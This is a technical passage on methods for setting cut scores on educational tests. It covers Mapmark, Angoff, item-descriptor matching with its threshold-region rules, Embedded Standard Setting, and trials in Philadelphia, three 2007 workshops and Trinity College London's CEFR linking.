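Wyse's 2009 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, examined how far a recorded cut score might be from the one a judge had in mind. The data came from the grade 12 pilot study, in which ACT ran Mapmark with 21 judges and a version of the Angoff method with 20, using equivalent panels. Each judge worked with 107 or 109 items, and the scale ran from 100 to 400.

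For Mapmark, Wyse analysed only the first round, when judges place a bookmark. The Bookmark rule sets the cut score at the lowest value in the gap after the last mastered item, so the cut score can be too low by at most the distance to the next item. One judge's cut score for Basic was 227 and the next item was at 230, so the cut score was at most 3 points too low.

Across the panel, this distance ranged from 1 to 4 points, averaging 1.7 for Basic, 1.9 for Proficient and 1.4 for Advanced. The error can only lower a cut score, so judges' errors can't cancel each other out. At most, the error would have inflated the share of students at or above Basic by 2.2 percentage points, Proficient by 2.3 and Advanced by 0.2. From the second round on, Mapmark judges choose a scale value directly, so the gaps no longer restrict them. However, they start from a median that may already be slightly low.

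The Angoff judges had a different problem, which was that their item ratings were inconsistent. Each rating implies a cut score, and a perfectly consistent judge's ratings would all imply the same one. In the first round for Basic, the cut score implied by a typical rating was 36 points away from the judge's overall cut score, and by the third round it was still 19 points away. Some of these errors cancelled out, but in the first round they still biased the Basic cut score by about 9 points, enough to change the share of students reaching that level by 10 percentage points. At Proficient and Advanced the bias was 1 point or less.

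Wyse gives no comparable figure for inconsistency in Mapmark. A judge who places one bookmark per level gives no second answer to check against the first, so she may be just as unsure as an Angoff judge, but no one can measure it. Also, the bias figure for Mapmark is a maximum, while the one for Angoff is an average.

Both kinds of error look small beside the disagreement among judges and between methods. In the first round, individual Mapmark judges put the cut score for Basic anywhere from 212 to 257. About 87% of students would reach the lowest of these and 45% the highest. The panels' overall cut scores, which are medians for Mapmark and means for Angoff, also differed:

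| Level | Mapmark, round 1 | Angoff, round 1 | Students at or above, Mapmark | Students at or above, Angoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 243 | 249 | 60% | 54% |
| Proficient | 266 | 286 | 34% | 15% |
| Advanced | 312 | 318 | 2.7% | 1.5% |

At Proficient, more than twice as many students would have passed under Mapmark. The errors Wyse measured account for less than 2 of the 20 points between the two cut scores. The panels may have understood the Proficient descriptor differently, or Mapmark judges may have stopped too early when they met an item that seemed harder than its place in the booklet, which would lower their cut scores. Wyse's measures can't detect either problem. The gap narrowed later, as the Angoff cut score fell to 280 by the third round and Mapmark's rose by a few points. Still, two equivalent panels with the same test and descriptors had started far apart, and nothing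 in the data shows which was closer to what the descriptors meant.

### Beyond twelfth-grade mathematics

Mathematics suits Mapmark because its topics tend to build on one another, which helped ACT make domains of very different difficulty. Schulz and Mitzel doubted that this would be possible in subjects such as reading. They thought the percentages might still help judges who understood the domains well, even if the domains were similar in difficulty. But they preferred to plan the domains before anyone writes the test, so that item writers can cover skills with an expected order of difficulty.

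ACT tried the method on another subject with the 2006 economics test, for which it built domains that teachers could recognise. It then ran a pilot study comparing two versions of the method, Mapmark with domains and the new Mapmark with whole booklet feedback. In the new version, judges still use the item map and place bookmarks in the first round. In the second, they read test booklets completed by students who scored at the cut score or in the middle of a level, and decide whether the work matches the descriptor.

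ACT reported that the two versions produced very similar cut scores and that judges liked both, though they rated whole booklets slightly higher. The governing board's committee chose whole booklets because domains take time and money to develop, while completed booklets exist for any subject and teachers already know how to read them. The committee also hoped that US states, most of which used the Bookmark method, would find the new version easier to adopt.

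The final economics meeting took place in March 2007, again with 31 judges. They gave higher ratings than Mapmark with domains had received on all five of the main questions that ACT repeated from 2005. Confidence averaged 4.77, up from 4.37, and effectiveness averaged 4.42, up from 4.28. The subject and panel had also changed, so it is risky to credit whole booklets with the improvement, but judges were no less satisfied without the domains. ACT also had a separate panel of economics educators sort students' booklets and test items into levels, and their classifications were consistent with the cut scores. This is a better check than a questionnaire because these educators had no part in setting the cut scores.

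NAEP used domain scores for only one test, although Schulz and Mitzel had thought they might prove to be Mapmark's most significant new feature. In NCES's *The Setting of Achievement Levels*, a list of the methods used for each subject, only the entry for 2005 mathematics mentions feedback on parts of the test. NCES describes the method for economics, and for science in 2009, simply as a bookmark method. For writing in 2011, NAEP used the body of work method, in which judges assess a student's responses as a whole.

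The item map has been used at least once outside NAEP. In *Higher education faculty engagement in a modified Mapmark standard setting* (2016), 18 university teachers spent a day setting a cut score for a communications test. They first set a cut score for each of four learning objectives, then used a Mapmark item map to view all four together and choose a single one for the test. The teachers found the process intuitive, and a majority supported the result.

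## How does item-descriptor matching arrive at a cut score?

In item-descriptor matching, a judge reads each item in the ordered item booklet and writes down the level descriptor that fits it best. She usually writes the lowest level for a run of items near the front and the highest for a run near the back. Between these runs, there are stretches where her answers switch back and forth between two neighbouring levels, and the cut scores go in those stretches. There are several ways to choose the exact point within a stretch, and they can give noticeably different results.

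### From Maryland to a published method

Item-descriptor matching grew out of Maryland's state testing programme. In 1991, the state's education department and the test publisher CTB McGraw-Hill worked out how to report scores on Maryland's new school performance tests. In 1993, the department and the research firm Westat developed procedures for setting additional cut scores on the 1992 tests. Ferrara and colleagues regard these procedures as an early version of item-descriptor matching. The non-profit American Institutes for Research refined the method for high-school course examinations in Philadelphia in 2000 and for tests of students and school principals in the Brazilian state of Bahia in 2002. Ferrara, Perie and Johnson presented it at a conference that year and finished their full account in 2008.

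Kanistra (2025), in *Linking ISE Digital to the CEFR*, traces the idea further back, to NAEP's practice of explaining points on its scale by describing what students there could do. She adds that such methods spread partly because the No Child Left Behind Act required US states to report which knowledge and skills students had mastered at each level.

### The matching question

For each item, judges ask which level descriptor most closely matches the knowledge and skills an examinee needs to answer it successfully. If an item is worth several points, they ask this for each score. The judges first discuss the items together, as in a Bookmark workshop, and then each records her matches alone. Organisers show the question on slides throughout the training and have judges repeat it to one another. Even so, Ferrara and colleagues report that some judges struggle to see how the matches will lead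 to a cut score.

Judges answering this question don't have to estimate a chance of success, whereas Angoff and Bookmark judges do. Ferrara and colleagues cite psychological research in which people learned to estimate probabilities only "moderately well" and remained prone to bias, and a study in which subject experts misjudged how hard items were. Judges also don't have to imagine a borderline examinee while they match. A 1997 report on NAEP found that judges had difficulty predicting how borderline students would perform.

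Ferrara and colleagues also argue that matching stays closer to the intended meaning of a cut score, because judges compare an item's demands directly with a level descriptor instead of estimating a percentage. This is plausible, but they had little evidence for it. They list the lack of research on how judges think as one concern about their method, and call their own claims about the task hypotheses.

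Judges imagine a borderline examinee when they place the cut score, though not when they match individual items to descriptors. Ferrara and colleagues recommend that judges first discuss how someone at the top of one level differs from someone at the bottom of the next. In Philadelphia, judges had to find the place where items begin to match what a student needs "just to pass the examination".

Judges also need a descriptor for the level below the lowest cut score, which Bookmark judges can do without. If a test has descriptors only for Basic, Proficient and Advanced, a very easy item on page 1 is closest to Basic, so the judge writes "Basic" there and on every page until the items become Proficient. Her answers don't change at the point where Basic begins, so they can't be used to set that cut score. With a descriptor for Below Basic, she can match the easiest items to it, and her answers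 then change where Basic begins.

Such a descriptor is awkward to write. The Council of Europe's *Relating Language Examinations to the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages* (2009) is a manual for linking language tests to a scale of six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2. The descriptors for these levels list what a person can do, and the manual notes that it is hard to describe in positive terms what someone who deserves to fail can do. For this reason, it describes the method as of doubtful use for a test with a single pass mark.

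The Philadelphia examinations had a single pass mark, and their organisers described only a passing student, to avoid having to describe failure. Judges wrote "yes", "no" or "maybe" beside each item, depending on whether its demands matched the description. A "no" on an easy item meant that it demanded less than the description did. With only one description, judges could not ask which of two was closer to the item, so they had to decide for themselves how close a match had to be.

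### The threshold region

Ferrara and colleagues start the threshold region at the first item that a judge matches to the higher of two levels after a consistent run of matches to the lower one. They end it just before the first three matches in a row to the higher level. The Council of Europe sets a stricter condition for the start, requiring at least three matches in a row to the lower level immediately before the region.

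A judge can also write "threshold region" beside an item directly, because it fits neither descriptor clearly or because she is undecided. Ferrara and colleagues tell judges to expect such items. Descriptors rarely separate levels sharply, and an item can be harder than its content suggests, for example because a wrong answer is tempting. According to *A Rasch-Informed Standard Setting Procedure*, the levels judges intend for items "never correspond exactly" with the measured difficulties.

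The region is useful only while this disorder stays near the boundary. If many of the hardest items matched to one level are harder than the easy items matched to the next level up, the region becomes very wide, and the Council of Europe warns that the method then loses its intuitive appeal. If the region covered half the booklet, the order of the items based on the descriptors would be quite different from their order based on test results, and no rule for placing a cut score inside the region could fix that.

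### An example with 46 pages

Ferrara and colleagues illustrate the rule with a 46-page booklet and one invented judge's matches:

| Pages | Matches, in order | Scale locations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | All Below Basic | 462 to 490 |
| **9–14** | Basic, Below Basic, Basic, Basic, Below Basic, Below Basic | 492, 496, 497, 497, 499, 499 |
| 15–19 | All Basic | 500 to 502 |
| **20–21** | Proficient, Basic | 504, 505 |
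| 22–32 | All Proficient | 507 to 514 |
| **33–38** | Advanced, Proficient, Proficient, Advanced, Advanced, Proficient | 515, 515, 515, 515, 516, 517 |
| 39–46 | All Advanced | 517 to 520 |

Bold page numbers mark the threshold regions. The first region starts on page 9, the first page matched to Basic. Pages 11 and 12 also match Basic, but page 13 does not. The first three consecutive matches to Basic are on pages 15 to 17, so the region ends on page 14.

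One question has a written answer worth up to three points. It appears on page 9 for the first point, page 28 for the second and page 36 for the third. The judge matches these pages to Basic, Proficient and Advanced, so a single question can help locate all three cut scores.

The first and third regions both have six pages, but the first spans 7 points of the scale and the third only 2, because the hardest items lie close together. A judge who counted pages would conclude that she was equally unsure about both boundaries, although on the scale she is much less sure where Basic begins.

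Requiring three matches in a row is a convention, which Ferrara and colleagues liken to the stopping rules of individual IQ tests. If two were enough, the first region would close after page 10 and the third after page 35. Changing one answer could also close the first region after page 10. If the judge had matched page 13 to Basic, pages 11 to 13 would form a run of three, and the region would shrink from six pages to two.

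### Placing the cut score in the region

Ferrara and colleagues recommend letting the judges place the cut score themselves. Each judge rereads the items in her region and looks for the first one whose demands are closer to the higher descriptor than to the lower. If she keeps all her earlier matches, this is always the item that opened the region, because by definition that item matched the higher level, so the instruction is useful only if she reconsiders those matches. She may decide that page 9 is an anomaly and that the items really change at page 11. Her cut score may lie anywhere in the region or at the first item after it, so for Basic it can be anything from 492 to 500. Judges keep direct control and can revise the cut score in later rounds, but two judges with identical matches may disagree by up to 8 points.

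Organisers can remove this freedom by telling judges to use the first item above the region. In the example this gives 500, 507 and 517, the highest values a judge could have chosen. The rule is demanding, because a student at 499 is still Below Basic despite having mastered every item in the first region, including the three that match Basic.

Another rule sets the cut score at the midpoint between the locations of each region's first and last items, which gives 495.5, 504.5 and 516. Ferrara and colleagues expect the midpoint to change less than a Bookmark cut score when item locations shift. New testing programmes often locate their items using a field test, in which students have little reason to try hard, and the locations may shift once the results count. If the item on page 9 moved from 492 to 494, the midpoint would rise by 1 point, while a Bookmark cut score set at that item would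 rise by 2. Shifts in the region's other items don't affect the midpoint unless one of them becomes the first or last item. In 2008, Ferrara and colleagues were still planning to test this advantage in two state programmes.

However, the midpoint does not depend on the matches inside the region. If pages 10 to 13 all matched Below Basic, the midpoint would be the same, even though the boundary would seem to lie much nearer the end of the region.

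Logistic regression takes every match into account. The analyst codes each item as 1 if it matches the higher level and 0 if it matches the lower, and fits this curve to the item locations x:

ln(p/(1 - p)) = a + bx

Here p is the chance that an item at x matches the higher level. The cut score is the value of x where p is one half, which is -a/b. The Council of Europe works through the calculation for another method, in which 15 judges put students' completed tests into levels. The share of judges who chose the higher level or above rises from 5 in 15 at a score of 32 to 11 in 15 at a score of 38. The fitted values are a = -10.3744 and b = 0.29358, so the cut score is 35.34.

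The cut score from item-descriptor matching depends on which items go into the calculation. Ferrara and colleagues let the analyst include or leave out the clear runs on either side of the region. With the runs included, pages 1 to 19 give a cut score for Basic of about 495.3, almost the same as the midpoint. With pages 9 to 14 alone, the curve slopes the wrong way, as if harder items were less likely to match Basic. The other two regions have the same problem. By definition, a region starts with a match to the higher level and ends just before a run of such matches, so its easiest item is matched to the higher level and its hardest is not. This makes leaving out the clear runs a bad idea, at least for a single judge's matches.

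Kaftandjieva (2010), in *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests*, describes a simpler calculation for judges who have sorted items into levels. It averages the difficulty of the items at each level and takes the midpoint between neighbouring averages. In the 46-page example, the averages for Below Basic and Basic are 482.8 and 499.3, so the midpoint is 491.1. This is below the whole threshold region because a few very easy items on the first pages pull down the Below Basic average. Those items don't help locate where Basic begins, so they should not have this much influence.

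| Way of placing the cut score | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own choice | 492 to 500 | 504 to 507 | 515 to 517 |
| First item above the region | 500 | 507 | 517 |
| Midpoint of the region | 495.5 | 504.5 | 516 |
| Logistic regression, clear runs included | 495.3 | 504.4 | 515.4 |
| Halfway between level averages | 491.1 | 505.0 | 514.0 |

The choice of rule changes the Advanced cut score by at most 3 points, but it can change the Basic cut score by almost 9, about the width of the whole Basic level under the midpoint rule. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before they see any matches, or they could pick the one whose result they like. Whichever rule they use, each judge has her own cut score for each level, and the panel's recommendation is the median of the judges' scores.

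Kanistra objects more broadly that item-descriptor matching, like the Angoff and Bookmark methods, lets mismatches between items and descriptors go unexamined, and that this weakens the cut scores. In the example, the three Below Basic items in the first region are harder than the Basic item on page 9, and none of the rules in the table requires anyone to find out why.

### Embedded Standard Setting and the fewest mismatches

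*Embedded Standard Setting* (Lewis and Cook, 2020) moves the matching much earlier, to when the items are written. Item writers aim each item at a particular level, and the cut scores come from "optimizing the relationship" between these target levels and the data from real examinees. If the relationship is strong enough, Lewis and Cook think the usual workshop is unnecessary or can be much smaller.

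The Iowa State Board of Education's *Alternate English Language Proficiency Assessment for the 21st Century (ELPA21)* (2023) explains that ten US states used this approach for a test of English for learners with the most significant cognitive disabilities. Teachers and other experts confirmed each item's target level before the field test. Afterwards, a panel met for two days to review the items whose difficulty did not fit their targets. A Level 2 item that Level 1 learners answer easily would be one example. Kanistra finds this kind of review missing elsewhere.

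The states voted to adjust the calculated cut scores for kindergarten and first grade because those scores left almost nobody proficient in speaking and writing. The adjustment raised the share of proficient pupils in those grades from about 1% to between 3% and 4%.

Item writers set their target levels before there are any field-test results, so if the targets agree with the difficulties, that is better evidence that the descriptors describe real progress than similar agreement in a matching workshop. A workshop judge knows the order of difficulty when she writes her matches and has just discussed why each item is harder than the ones before it, so some of the agreement between her matches and the order may come from knowing the order.

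The simplest way to find the best fit between levels and difficulties is to count mismatches. A mismatch is an item from the lower level above the cut score or an item from the higher level below it. The analyst tries every position in the booklet and keeps the one with the fewest. The same rule works for a judge's matches, and it doesn't require a threshold region. For the lower boundary in the 46-page example, it leaves a three-way tie:

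| Position of the cut score | Basic items below it | Below Basic items above it | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before page 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| After page 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After page 14 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the cut score is the location of the first item above the cut, these positions give 492, 497 and 500. Nothing in the data favors one of these scores over the others, and together they cover the whole range open to a judge who chooses for herself. For Proficient, 504 and 507 tie with one mismatch each. For Advanced, the cut with the fewest mismatches, two, is between pages 35 and 36. But the items on both pages lie at 515, so no value on the printed scale separates them.

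Ties like these occur with other booklets too. The Council of Europe gives a fictitious example in which the threshold region runs from item 14 to item 18, and two possible cut positions each leave two mismatches. Kaftandjieva found a tie in a real judge's sorting of a 27-item test. She used a technique from medical diagnosis to look for the cut score with the best balance of correctly classified items on each side. At the boundary between levels A2 and B1, two cut scores were equally good. A third value was best on a second criterion, but it was already the best cut score for the next boundary up. She chose the lower of the two tied values, 10 correct answers, because the A2/B1 boundary was the lowest of the three.

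One way to reduce ties is to weight each mismatch by its distance from the cut score, so that an item 1 point on the wrong side counts less than one 7 points away. The total distance is smallest at 497 for Basic and at 515 for Advanced. For Proficient, every value from 504 to 505 ties for the smallest total, but the range is so narrow that the tie hardly matters. This weighting is reasonable, but it is another choice that the organisers have to make and defend.

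Levels can correlate strongly with item difficulties and still not give a clear cut score. In the 46-page example, numbering the levels from 1 to 4 gives a correlation of 0.87 with the item locations, but the boundary for Basic is still a three-way tie. Researchers have suggested correlation as a check on Embedded Standard Setting, but Kim and Cai (2025), in *Embedding Embedded Standard Setting*, object that it also depends on how many levels there are and how the items are spread across them. They instead build the target levels into the IRT model as predictors of difficulty. In data from the ten-state English test, the targets predicted difficulty well. Few applications have been published so far. In April 2026, the conference paper *A Comparison of Combined Scoring and Standard-setting approaches* described the procedure as "not yet well represented in the literature".

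### Does the response probability criterion drop out?

Ferrara and colleagues say that one advantage of their method is that it does not rely on a response probability. The judge's task does not, but the cut score does. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that the response probability may make a standard easier or harder to reach.

In one respect, item-descriptor matching depends more on the criterion than Bookmark does. When the criterion changes, the instructions give a Bookmark judge a reason to move her bookmark, though judges tend not to. A matching judge has no reason to change her matches, because her task stays the same. Under the one-parameter model, her threshold regions also stay the same, so every cut score moves by as much as the item locations do.

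When items differ in discrimination, the criterion can also create a threshold region. Suppose the two items below fall between a run of Basic items and a run of Proficient items.

| Item | Match | Difficulty, b | Discrimination, a | Location at 0.50 | Location at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Basic | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Y | Proficient | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

At 0.50, item X comes first and the matches change from Basic to Proficient with no threshold region. At 0.67, item Y comes first and the two items form a threshold region 0.45 logits wide. Someone reading the judge's form would then think she was unsure about the boundary, although she gave the same answers both times.

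Organisers can order the booklet without a criterion by using the percentage of students who answered each item correctly, as the Philadelphia organisers did in 2000. But they also had to express the judges' cut scores on the test's scale, and for that they located the items with a criterion of 0.50.

The Basket method gives judges what the Council of Europe considers logically the same task as item-descriptor matching, but it avoids the criterion completely. Judges sort items into levels without any information about difficulty, and the cut score is a count of items, so no item needs a location. If a judge puts two items in A1, seven in A2 and twelve in B1, anyone at B1 should answer at least 21 items correctly. But Kaftandjieva points out that a judge who ranked the items in the reverse order of their real difficulty would get the same cut score, as long as each level had the same number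 of items.

Organisers who use item locations cannot choose a criterion from a descriptor alone, because it describes what a student "can do" but not how reliably. Ferrara and colleagues treat the choice as a policy decision and believe policymakers and others with a stake in the results should help make it.

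## What did the trials of item-descriptor matching find?

The published trials are good evidence that judges can do the matching task and usually agree more closely after discussing it. The trials are much weaker evidence that the resulting cut scores are right. In one of the best documented applications, an English test run by Trinity College London, the cut scores did not come from the matches between tasks and levels.

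### The Philadelphia science examination

Teachers first used the method operationally in April 2000, to set pass marks for two high-school course examinations in Philadelphia. Ferrara and colleagues describe in detail the science panel, whose judges practised on released NAEP history items and then compared each science item with the description of a passing student. The table shows each judge's threshold region, the stretch where the judge's answers were mixed, and the cut score the judge later placed.

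| Judge | Items in threshold region | Scale scores of region | Cut placed between items | Cut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–42 | 189–203 | 37 and 38 | 200 |
| 2 | 21–30 | 189–194 | 24 and 25 | 191 |
| 3 | 13–28 | 186–193 | 28 and 29 | 193 |
| 4 | 24–32 | 191–196 | 23 and 24 | 190 |
| 5 | 17–47 | 187–207 | 37 and 38 | 200 |

The five regions together ran from item 13 to item 47, and only items 24 to 28 fell in all of them. The judges agreed that the combined region was too wide. They discussed the items at both ends and settled on items 20 to 41. Judges 2 and 4 kept their regions, which were already within the new limits, and the others trimmed theirs.

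The judges took about 20 minutes to place the cut scores. Two chose 200, and the other three chose values from 190 to 193. They discussed the difference, but none of them would change their choice.

The organisers then told the judges that 67% of students in the field test would pass with a cut score of 191, and 55% with a cut score of 200. They said they wanted some convergence, though not unanimity, and asked a new question: which is the first item that students must answer correctly to show they know enough science to pass? The judges agreed on a line between items 29 and 30. This put the cut score at 194, which 64% of the field-test students would have reached.

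This agreement is an odd success for item-descriptor matching, because the question that produced it doesn't mention the description of a passing student and resembles the Bookmark question more than the matching one. The matching itself had left the panel 10 scale points apart. No judge had put the cut score between items 29 and 30, and that position lay outside judge 3's original region.

### Three workshops in 2007

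In summer 2007, three panels each used item-descriptor matching to set two cut scores for high-school course examinations. The judges worked in two rounds, and before the second round the organisers told them where they agreed and disagreed. The table shows the pages of the ordered item booklet where the judges placed their cut scores.

| Examination and level | Median page, round 1 | Median page, round 2 | Lowest to highest, round 1 | Lowest to highest, round 2 |
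|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Proficient | 44.5 | 41 | 31–48 | 33–45 |
| Biology, Basic | 18.5 | 18 | 11–28 | 18–20 |
| Environmental and earth science, Proficient | 44 | 43.5 | 28–50 | 37–48 |
| Environmental and earth science, Basic | 14.5 | 17.5 | 9–28 | 16–28 |
| English, Proficient | 33 | 32.5 | 23–37 | 27–34 |
| English, Basic | 18 | 17 | 11–20 | 11–19 |

The judges on the biology panel converged most. The range of their page choices fell from 17 pages to 12 at Proficient and from 17 to 2 at Basic, where at least half of them ended on page 18. In environmental and earth science, the range for Basic fell from 19 pages to 12, but at least one judge stayed on page 28, far above the median.

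The English results are harder to interpret. At Basic, the range barely changed, from 9 pages to 8. At Proficient, Ferrara and colleagues report that it fell from 14 pages to 13, but the lowest and highest pages they give for the second round, 27 and 34, are only 7 pages apart. One of those three second-round figures must be wrong, so the English panel's range at Proficient either barely changed or halved.

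Ferrara and colleagues treat the narrower ranges as evidence that the method works, and expected a third round to narrow them further. But judges who learn where they disagree and then vote again will tend to converge under any method. The range shrinks whether they move because a colleague pointed out something they had missed in an item or because they dislike being the outlier. The range is also a fragile measure because it depends entirely on the two most extreme judges.

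Some workshops encourage judges to agree. The *AVANT STAMP for CEFR Cut Scores Technical Report*, from Avant Assessment, which sells language tests, describes a "consensus-building discussion" between the round in which judges match items and the final review. In the Trinity report, Kanistra warns that judges who give identical ratings more than 90% of the time, or far more often than a statistical model of their ratings predicts, may feel pressure to conform.

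You can't tell from agreement within one panel, even honest agreement, what another panel would have done. In ACT's pilot study, the Mapmark and Angoff panels started 20 points apart at Proficient on the same test. Ferrara and colleagues report no such comparison for item-descriptor matching and leave comparisons with other methods to future applications.

### The claim about drifting difficulties

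In their paper, Ferrara and colleagues also list robustness to small changes in item difficulty among the method's advantages. They planned to check this by setting cut scores on field-test data in two state programmes and re-examining them a year later, when results from the live tests came in. They report no findings from that check in the paper, so the claim there rests on an argument about the midpoint rule, which puts the cut score halfway between the first and last items of the threshold region.

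The argument holds if the items drift independently. If the locations of the threshold region's first and last items each typically drift by an amount s, the midpoint typically drifts by s/√2, or about 0.71s. That is 29% less than a Bookmark cut score tied to one item, which drifts by the full s. This advantage disappears if the items drift together. For example, if students try harder on the live test and every item becomes easier by the same amount on a fixed scale, the midpoint moves by that amount too.

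A bigger problem is that Ferrara and colleagues prefer to let judges place the cut score themselves. A cut score that a judge places at one item drifts with that item, as a Bookmark cut score does. Organisers who want protection from this drift have to use a calculated cut score, which gives the judges less control.

### From schoolchildren to adults and languages

Some methods ask teachers to imagine a student who is barely Proficient. Having met many such students helps them do this, but nobody teaches a cross-section of the adult population. In *Setting standards to a scientific literacy test for adults*, a German study published in 2017, Haschke, Kampa and colleagues give this as a reason for using item-descriptor matching. They argue that imagining such a person is already demanding, and is harder when the population is very mixed or little studied.

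This is a good reason to prefer the matching task, but organisers get the full benefit only if they calculate the cut score from the matches instead of asking judges to place it.

Language testers were interested because the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), the A1 to C2 scale, already has written descriptors, and examination boards want to report their results on it. Harsch and Kanistra (2020), in *Using an Innovative Standard-setting Approach to Align Integrated and Independent Writing Tasks*, linked a suite of English examinations to the scale by combining item-descriptor matching with benchmarking, in which judges assign levels to candidates' work. Some of the writing tasks were integrated, meaning candidates wrote from source texts, and others were independent.

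Kanistra then studied the method for her doctorate. The University of Bremen's *Exploring the feasibility of using the Item Descriptor (ID) method* describes a project on a test aimed only at level B2. In interviews afterwards, judges recalled what they had been thinking. The stated reason for the project was that language testers had not researched the method well. *Evaluating the Item Descriptor (ID) Matching Method* (Kanistra, 2026) extends the work by comparing face-to-face and virtual workshops, using corpus linguistics and AI models to analyse the judges' discussions.

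Kanistra writes in the Trinity report that, in her research on writing tests, the method was reliable in both settings and the judges' experience or employment by the examination board had little influence on the results. Stable results across settings are better evidence than judges converging in one room. The evidence would be stronger if it came from researchers who had not helped to develop this version of the method.

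### Matching tasks and performances at Trinity

Trinity's test, ISE Digital, covers all six CEFR levels in speaking, writing, listening and reading. For speaking and writing, Trinity assembled 15 judges, ten from outside and five from its own staff, and kept the two groups apart throughout the online workshops. The judges took the test before they began judging.

The judges first matched each task to one of three bands (A1–A2, B1–B2 or C1–C2) and named the CEFR scales that justified the match. They then rated real performances: 16 spoken ones, 15 short online messages and 13 longer texts written from sources. Trinity took its cut scores from the performances that the judges thought best represented each level. It used the task matches to check whether its writers had hit the levels they were aiming for.

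The matches gave mixed results as a check on whether tasks fit their intended levels. For an easy speaking task written for A1–A2, 50% to 64% of matches were to descriptors in that band, depending on the CEFR scale. But for a task written mainly for C1–C2, 47% to 60% were to B1–B2 descriptors. Kanistra describes this as strong alignment with the adjacent level, which suits an adaptive test whose tasks should be accessible to neighbouring levels. The result could equally be read as showing that the task missed its intended level.

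Some judges also misunderstood the question. Trinity wanted the lowest level at which a candidate could meet a task's demands, but these judges recorded the highest level a candidate could display on the task. Because they didn't give the minimum as well, Trinity could not correct the data. The same confusion affected the writing tasks. It arises easily with open-ended work, which doesn't have one correct answer as a multiple-choice item does. Beginners and experts can both respond to a request for advice in a group chat, for example, but at very different levels.

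One judge, for example, commented that a good A2 writer could manage a writing task, a B1 writer would be comfortable with it, and a B2 writer would have little room to show B2 language. The natural match was A2–B1, but the form had no such band, so the judge chose B1–B2. In the original method, the judge could have written "threshold region".

The performance ratings look better, though the most flattering figures measure the wrong thing. After discussion, the correlation between one judge's ratings and the rest of the panel's was 0.96 for speaking, 0.96 for the online messages and 0.93 for writing from sources. Exact agreement was much lower:

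| Task type | Exact agreement, round 1 | Exact agreement, round 2 | Expected by the model, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 43.2% | 45.8% | 43.3% |
| Online messages | 29.6% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| Writing from sources | 41.0% | 46.8% | 43.2% |

Exact agreement is a strict test here because judges could also use intermediate levels such as B1+. Even so, the contrast between correlation and exact agreement matters for cut scores. A judge who rates every performance one level higher than everyone else still correlates perfectly with the panel, because the order is the same, but would put every cut score in a different place. For speaking, Kanistra estimates that the most lenient judge's second-round ratings were about two CEFR levels above the harshest judge's, although the averages in her table suggest a gap closer to one.

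Trinity also calculated decision consistency, which is the share of candidates who would fall on the same side of a cut score if they took an equivalent test. By one of its two calculations, consistency at the B1 speaking cut score is 92%, compared with the 57% expected by chance. At the A1 cut score it is 99.6%, but chance would give about 99% because nearly everyone is above A1. A cut score far from most candidates' scores will have high consistency almost wherever it is placed. A useful test needs high consistency, but this cannot show that the cut score between two levels is where the descriptors put it.

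### Why Trinity clustered the listening and reading items

For listening and reading, Trinity used Kanistra's Principled Cut Score approach, which calculates cut scores from test data, instead of convening a panel. Kanistra says she developed it partly because of her objection to unexamined mismatches and partly because the CEFR doesn't specify how much of what it describes a candidate must be able to do. Judges can therefore match items to levels consistently and still have no defensible way to decide where the cut score goes.

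The two pairs of skills also produce different material. Speaking and writing yield performances that a judge can hear or read, while the listening and reading tests consist of multiple-choice items. Trinity had large calibrated banks of these items, written with particular levels in mind, which is the kind of material a data-driven method needs. It could also include items from DIALANG, a retired diagnostic test with an established link to the CEFR.

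For listening, the calculation began with 258 items, 16 of them from DIALANG, and the answers of 2,359 candidates:

1. A regression identified 133 items that each made a significant contribution to predicting candidates' ability.
2. Trinity compared each item's difficulty with the candidates' average ability, to avoid placing cut scores at the extremes of the scale.
3. It grouped neighbouring items into clusters. Starting with the easiest item in a cluster, it tested each harder item against it and began a new cluster when the difference became statistically significant. This produced 11 clusters.
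4. It tested how well each cluster predicted ability on its own, and dropped two that did so poorly.
5. It placed the cut scores in or beside the remaining clusters, which Kanistra calls threshold regions.

These regions have little in common with those of item-descriptor matching, where a judge's region is a run of items whose content fits two descriptors. Trinity's clusters contain items of similar measured difficulty, whatever their content.

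Their boundaries also depend on how many people answered each item. The test in step 3 divides the difference between two difficulties by its standard error:

t = (d₁ - d₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

More answers mean smaller standard errors, so smaller differences in difficulty count as significant. In the listening data, item 92 started a new cluster because it was 0.39 logits harder than item 71. Item 124 was 0.43 logits harder than item 92 but stayed in the same cluster, because that comparison used far fewer answers. With more candidates, Trinity would have drawn different clusters from the same items.

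The regression in step 1 is less informative than it looks, because the estimates of candidates' ability come from their answers to the same items used to predict it. This almost guarantees a close fit, and all 258 items together explained 98.8% of the variation in ability.

Neither step shows which cluster belongs to B1 and which to B2, so Trinity used the DIALANG items to match clusters to levels. For reading, it used those items' positions among the clusters to choose cut scores of -2.33, -1.05, -0.04, 1.10, 2.18 and 3.35 logits for A1 to C2, and it kept neighbouring cut scores at least one logit apart. The method still depends on human judgement, because an earlier standard-setting panel assigned the DIALANG items their levels. Any mistakes that panel made carry over to Trinity's cut scores.

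Trinity used one approach for speaking and writing and the other for listening and reading, so no skill has cut scores from both. Its results cannot show whether a panel matching the listening items to descriptors would have set the same cut scores.

### What vague descriptors do to the matches

Every version of the matching task depends on descriptors that judges can tell apart. Ferrara and colleagues say the method works only as well as its descriptors, and in 2008 they found little research on how the wording affects cut scores. The study they describe most fully, a small one by Mills and Jaeger from 1998, compared general descriptors based on the test's specifications with more specific ones based on its items. Judges said the specific descriptors suited the task better.

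That finding is about what judges prefer, and Ferrara and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other tests or methods. Also, when organisers base descriptors on a test's own items, agreement among judges partly reflects how the descriptors were written, and it may not carry over to the next version of the test. For example, if a descriptor mentions calculating the median because one item requires it, judges will match that item easily and agree with one another.

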